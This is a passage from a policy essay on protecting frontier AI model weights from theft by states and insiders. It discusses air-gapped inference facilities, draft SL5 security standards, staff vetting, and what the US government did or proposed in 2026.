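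RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) avoids this problem by proposing a facility that only runs finished models and does no training. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods on the most critical components, proving mathematically that each design meets its specification. The facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very little physical access. RAND acknowledges that these restrictions limit general use, and recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

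In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, who is at RAND, and Young made similar choices for the same problem. Their data centre has no networking and hardly any staff on site, and it serves users who can wait for an answer. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside", and that designers should start by removing every feature the job does not need.

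OpenAI was wary of the word "airgap", which it called underspecified. It argued that computers need management, which requires some form of access. It preferred flexible isolation that would let the most sensitive systems work offline, but accepted that this would not suit internet-facing tools. Aschenbrenner demanded fully air-gapped data centres for running models as well as training them.

The two later designs come closer to Aschenbrenner's proposal, but only because they cover fewer uses. The draft standard isolates models that a lab uses internally, and RAND's facility serves a few customers who can accept the restrictions. Neither shows how to run a service like ChatGPT behind an air gap. OpenAI's complaint about the term "air-gapped" still has some force, because the draft standard applies it to a network that can include several sites joined by encrypted links. An air gap also doesn't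 keep every attacker out. RAND includes ways to cross one in its list of attack routes and cites a survey of fifteen years of attempts by states to do so.

### How new is any of this?

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". In 2026 it described an SL5 facility that could be built with proven technologies. Chips improved in between, but much of the difference seems to come from the task. RAND's earlier doubts were about defending an internet-connected system with off-the-shelf products, and it wanted new devices for models in public use. The 2026 design gives up most of the connectivity that made this difficult. It is still a design, and RAND recommends starting detailed engineering and prototypes. Although the parts are proven, nobody has yet shown that the whole facility would keep out a determined state.

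The draft standard also relies heavily on existing practice. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an extension of SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue already includes two-person approval, double doors and rules against data leaving a network. The draft standard adds details for AI, such as the limit on what can leave an enclave and the requirement that accelerators run only signed code. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), also a draft, starts from the security of older supercomputing centres, which strongly influenced the architecture of AI data centres. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier training centres are a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value in one place and attract such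 capable attackers.

Both views can be right. Engineers know how to shield a room or isolate a network, though they have rarely had to do it for a commercial data centre full of GPUs. But a lab cannot yet buy accelerators that meet the draft standard, which requires tamper-resistant chips that control access to their own memory without relying on the CPU. Chip makers need years to develop such features, and a lab that waits until a design is finished can no longer influence it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

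## What could the state add, and at what cost?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 "will likely require assistance from the national security community". In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner went further, arguing that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it would probably succeed even against an all-out private effort. He wrote that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. He takes this estimate from one unnamed security expert and gives no calculation. RAND's own experts disagreed so widely about state attackers that one person's estimate is weak evidence.

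The estimate also compares only two cases, a lab working alone and a government project. Most later proposals fall between the two, with companies keeping their labs and the state supplying what the companies cannot get elsewhere.

### What a company could buy or imitate

| Contribution | What a lab can do alone | What needs the state |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Interviews, references, court records, monitoring at work | Checks against intelligence files |
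| Penalties for leaks | Dismissal and lawsuits | Prison |
| Intelligence on attackers | Reports from commercial security firms | Intercepted messages and other secret sources |
| Testing | Hired testers and its own AI models | The secret tools of agencies such as the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency |
| Physical defence | SCIF-grade buildings and guards | A force that can resist soldiers |
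| Money and technology | Much of the cost | Tamper protection developed for the government |

Vetting staff is the hardest case. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five levels by what they can access. The lab runs baseline checks at the lowest level, and at the top two it interviews employees and their references and verifies the answers. Only staff at the fifth level may enter the shielded areas unescorted, and they must go in pairs. The draft calls this the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances but leaves open whether it is strong enough. If it isn't, labs could seek government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers.

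Nevo suggests a middle course, in which two federal agencies develop the screening process and Congress adjusts employment law where necessary. He cites as a precedent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires the companies that run nuclear power plants to screen workers before letting them in unescorted.

The draft standard also uses a two-person rule to make up for weak vetting. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people can reach the weights and that each has a 1% chance of working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. The chance that at least two do, which a theft would require under the rule, is about 9%. Without the rule, vetting that halved each person's risk would only lower the 40% to about 22%. This calculation treats the recruits as independent, although a service with one recruit can use that person to find a second. Still, a lab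 can apparently make up for a good deal of weak vetting through its own procedures. The two-person rule only works for weights, because one person who remembers a method can pass it on alone.

Only the state can threaten prison, but it already does so for trade-secret theft, as the Ding case showed. Heavier penalties for leaks might deter more people, but they would also make it riskier for employees to reveal that their own lab is careless.

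Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises to test labs' security. The testers would use software flaws unknown to the manufacturer, break into buildings, and try out what a dishonest employee could do. The agencies may no longer be able to use a flaw for spying once they reveal it to a lab.

Nevo also wants the intelligence agencies to warn labs regularly about plots to steal or sabotage AI systems, and to speed up clearances for the staff who need to read the warnings. It is unclear how much the agencies could tell the labs. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

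Money is the easiest state contribution for AI companies to replace. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, and large AI companies already spend that much on ordinary data centres. But the government also has anti-tamper technology that it has sometimes refused to share and that companies cannot buy elsewhere.

### Slower research and the commons problem

Nevo gives two reasons why labs won't pay for enough security on their own. A lab suffers only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model. And if it spends heavily on security while its competitors don't, it falls behind them.

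Aschenbrenner supposes that security slows a lab's research by 10%. He argues that each lab has a commercial reason to refuse this slowdown, but that the country would be better off if all of them accepted it, because slower progress that stays American is worth more than faster progress that China steals at once.

The comparison is lopsided because it assumes that without strict security a thief gets everything immediately. A fairer comparison would measure how much of a lab's lead the security preserves. A lab that works 10% more slowly does 10.8 months' work in a year, so it loses 1.2 months to a rival that doesn't slow down. If the lab has a six-month lead that theft would wipe out, the slowdown is worthwhile for a year or two, but after five years it would use up the whole lead. If the rival is also catching up by hiring researchers or distilling models, strict security preserves less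 than six months of the lead.

Nobody has measured the 10% either. Confidential computing alone added at least 10% overhead in most of Asad and Grunseid's training tests, though training is only part of research. Working in shielded rooms, waiting for signed code and sending disks by courier would add to that.

Nevo answers the slowdown objection by proposing that the country develop the tools now and deploy them only if AI becomes important enough to national security. He argues that having them ready doesn't in itself slow anyone down. Thiergart and colleagues similarly want a lab to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Waiting to deploy avoids five years of slower work, but it doesn't protect methods that leak before the switch, and a lab in a close race will be reluctant to switch. Aschenbrenner would rather tighten security step by step, because he expects the government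 to demand a crackdown eventually and thinks a sudden one would disrupt research far more.

The commons argument is a good reason for a rule that binds every lab, because a lab that tightens its security alone gains little if a thief can take a similar model from a careless competitor. The state can make all the labs tighten their security together, a power that isn't in the table. It can do that by regulation, without building or guarding anything.

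### How far the proposals go

The more modest proposals leave the labs in charge. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended working with companies to raise security requirements for labs and data centres. IAPS (2025), another think tank, urged the federal government to use its "unique capabilities and authorities" against theft and tampering. In 2026 IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, recommended guidelines for protecting weights, with a prototype in a government facility. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues for helping labs protect unreleased models, for which weight security matters most.

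Nevo's sprint is much larger. The White House would coordinate it over two to three years. The NSA would help labs audit their software, the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure code, and the Commerce Department would trace where the hardware comes from. The Defense or Energy Department would first build small pilot data centres that run models but don't do the main training. Full-scale sites would follow, which the government would own and operate with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo says each step would be useful even without the whole programme.

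He leaves open whether the government would require labs to use the results, reward them for it or let them choose. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) take a firmer line in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, considers what a government-backed project to build superintelligence would need to be secure, which is close to what Aschenbrenner's expert had in mind.

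These authors agree more about what help labs need than about who decides when a lab must accept it.

### What the US government has done

By early December 2026, the government had offered labs help against theft, but its main measures did not oblige them to take it. The most relevant measure is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June. It gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI, including against distillation. The help "may" include threat intelligence, joint testing, vetting, shared research and better protection for data centres. This is close to Nevo's list, but the agencies do not have to provide any particular item. The memorandum also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities for the government's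 own agencies.

Some of the debate is about whether AI labs should count as critical infrastructure, like power grids and hospitals. That status brings a responsible federal agency and channels for sharing warnings, but does not by itself require any particular level of security. The memorandum offers labs technical support similar to that given to defence contractors, which are already a critical infrastructure sector. Labs that accept this support could therefore get much of the practical benefit without the status.

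Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, also mentions theft. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from adversaries. But its instructions are mostly about other things. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order focuses on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The order's section on criminal law targets people who use AI to break into computers and does not mention people who steal AI.

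The government has been more forceful about who may use a model. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence and sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Ten days later, the administration directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the worldwide shutdown at 18 days. By October, the administration had a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described as a "de facto" licensing system, but it had not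 published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

None of this stops a thief from copying weights off a lab's servers. Early access could even add a little risk by giving one more organisation a way to reach an unreleased model. The order does call for protections against hacking and dishonest insiders on the government's side.

Export controls on weights have a similar limit, because they restrain companies that want to move weights abroad openly but don't stop thieves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

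The accord of 29 September 2026 could eventually cover both theft and release. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the terms as "police yourselves". According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. If the standards include protection against theft, auditors could show which labs are falling short. A voluntary accord still leaves much of the commons problem unsolved, because a company can withdraw when security becomes expensive.

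The White House launched an AI task force in October. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work but that security also requires working with the government.

### Would the state keep the secrets any better?

Governments lose secrets too. Aschenbrenner lists the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government among the feats of foreign spies. Clearance files record debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which are useful to anyone trying to recruit a spy. If the state vetted lab employees, it would create more such files.

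The Associated Press reported that someone breached an unclassified CIA system in November 2026 (*An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter said that classified systems were unaffected (DiMolfetta, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, 2026). If that is right, the breach supports separating networks, which a lab can do itself.

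Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and he gave the head of the NSA as his source. An official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a joint test with US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. The official's account is the safer one to rely on, and even that account undermines the assumption that classified networks are secure. It also weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that private companies lack expertise in state-level attacks, since a company supplied the tool used in the test.

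Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect but says companies do no better. He mentions that Russian hackers stole the emails of Microsoft's executives, along with government emails that Microsoft hosted. The public cases don't show whether the government or a company would lose less to the same attacker, which is the comparison that matters. They do suggest that a lab would be unwise to hand its security over to the state entirely.

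### Foreign researchers

American security clearances normally go only to US citizens, and frontier labs employ many people who are not. The CNAS list includes both tighter lab security and attracting top AI talent from around the world, two goals that are in tension.

Aschenbrenner thinks dozens of people must know a breakthrough's details. If clearance were needed only for them, most foreign colleagues could stay. But he also wants all research staff to work in SCIFs, which would shut out far more people. A private scheme doesn't have to require citizenship, though a lab will find it harder to check someone's past in another country.

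The engineers in both criminal cases, at Google and OpenAI, were foreign nationals. A citizenship rule would have excluded them, but it would also have excluded many colleagues who have not been accused of any wrongdoing, and it would not stop a foreign intelligence service from recruiting an American.

### Power and the race

State help can come with state control. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or substantially change, without the government's approval, an AI system on which the armed forces depend. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Anthropic has already clashed with the administration over military uses of its models. A lab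 that relied on the government for guards, staff clearances and warnings of attack would find it harder to refuse such uses.

Secrecy makes this harder to check. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August, lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while officials worked out safety measures with companies in secret. Some details have to stay secret because they would help attackers, but the government could still publish what powers it has over a lab and who oversees their use.

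The danger grows with central control. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) tentatively concludes that merging the Western labs' efforts would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. The paper leaves open whether a merger would even improve security, since a single project would have fewer places to guard but would be a more tempting target. The objection about concentrated power applies much less to a lab that accepts NSA testing and can end the arrangement.

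In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object that a crash government programme to build superintelligence would alarm rival states, which might sabotage it before it could succeed. Aschenbrenner thinks the most dangerous race comes from theft. He argues that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could slow down and make its systems safe, but with a lead of one or two months it would have no time for caution.

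Both arguments can hold, because they concern different policies. Hendrycks and his co-authors object to a state bid for dominance, but they also want to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. But a rival can't easily tell a well-guarded lab from a secret weapons programme. Besides the guidelines against weight theft, IFP recommends one response to this problem: talks with China on managing the risks of rapid AI progress, and work on ways to verify what each side is doing.
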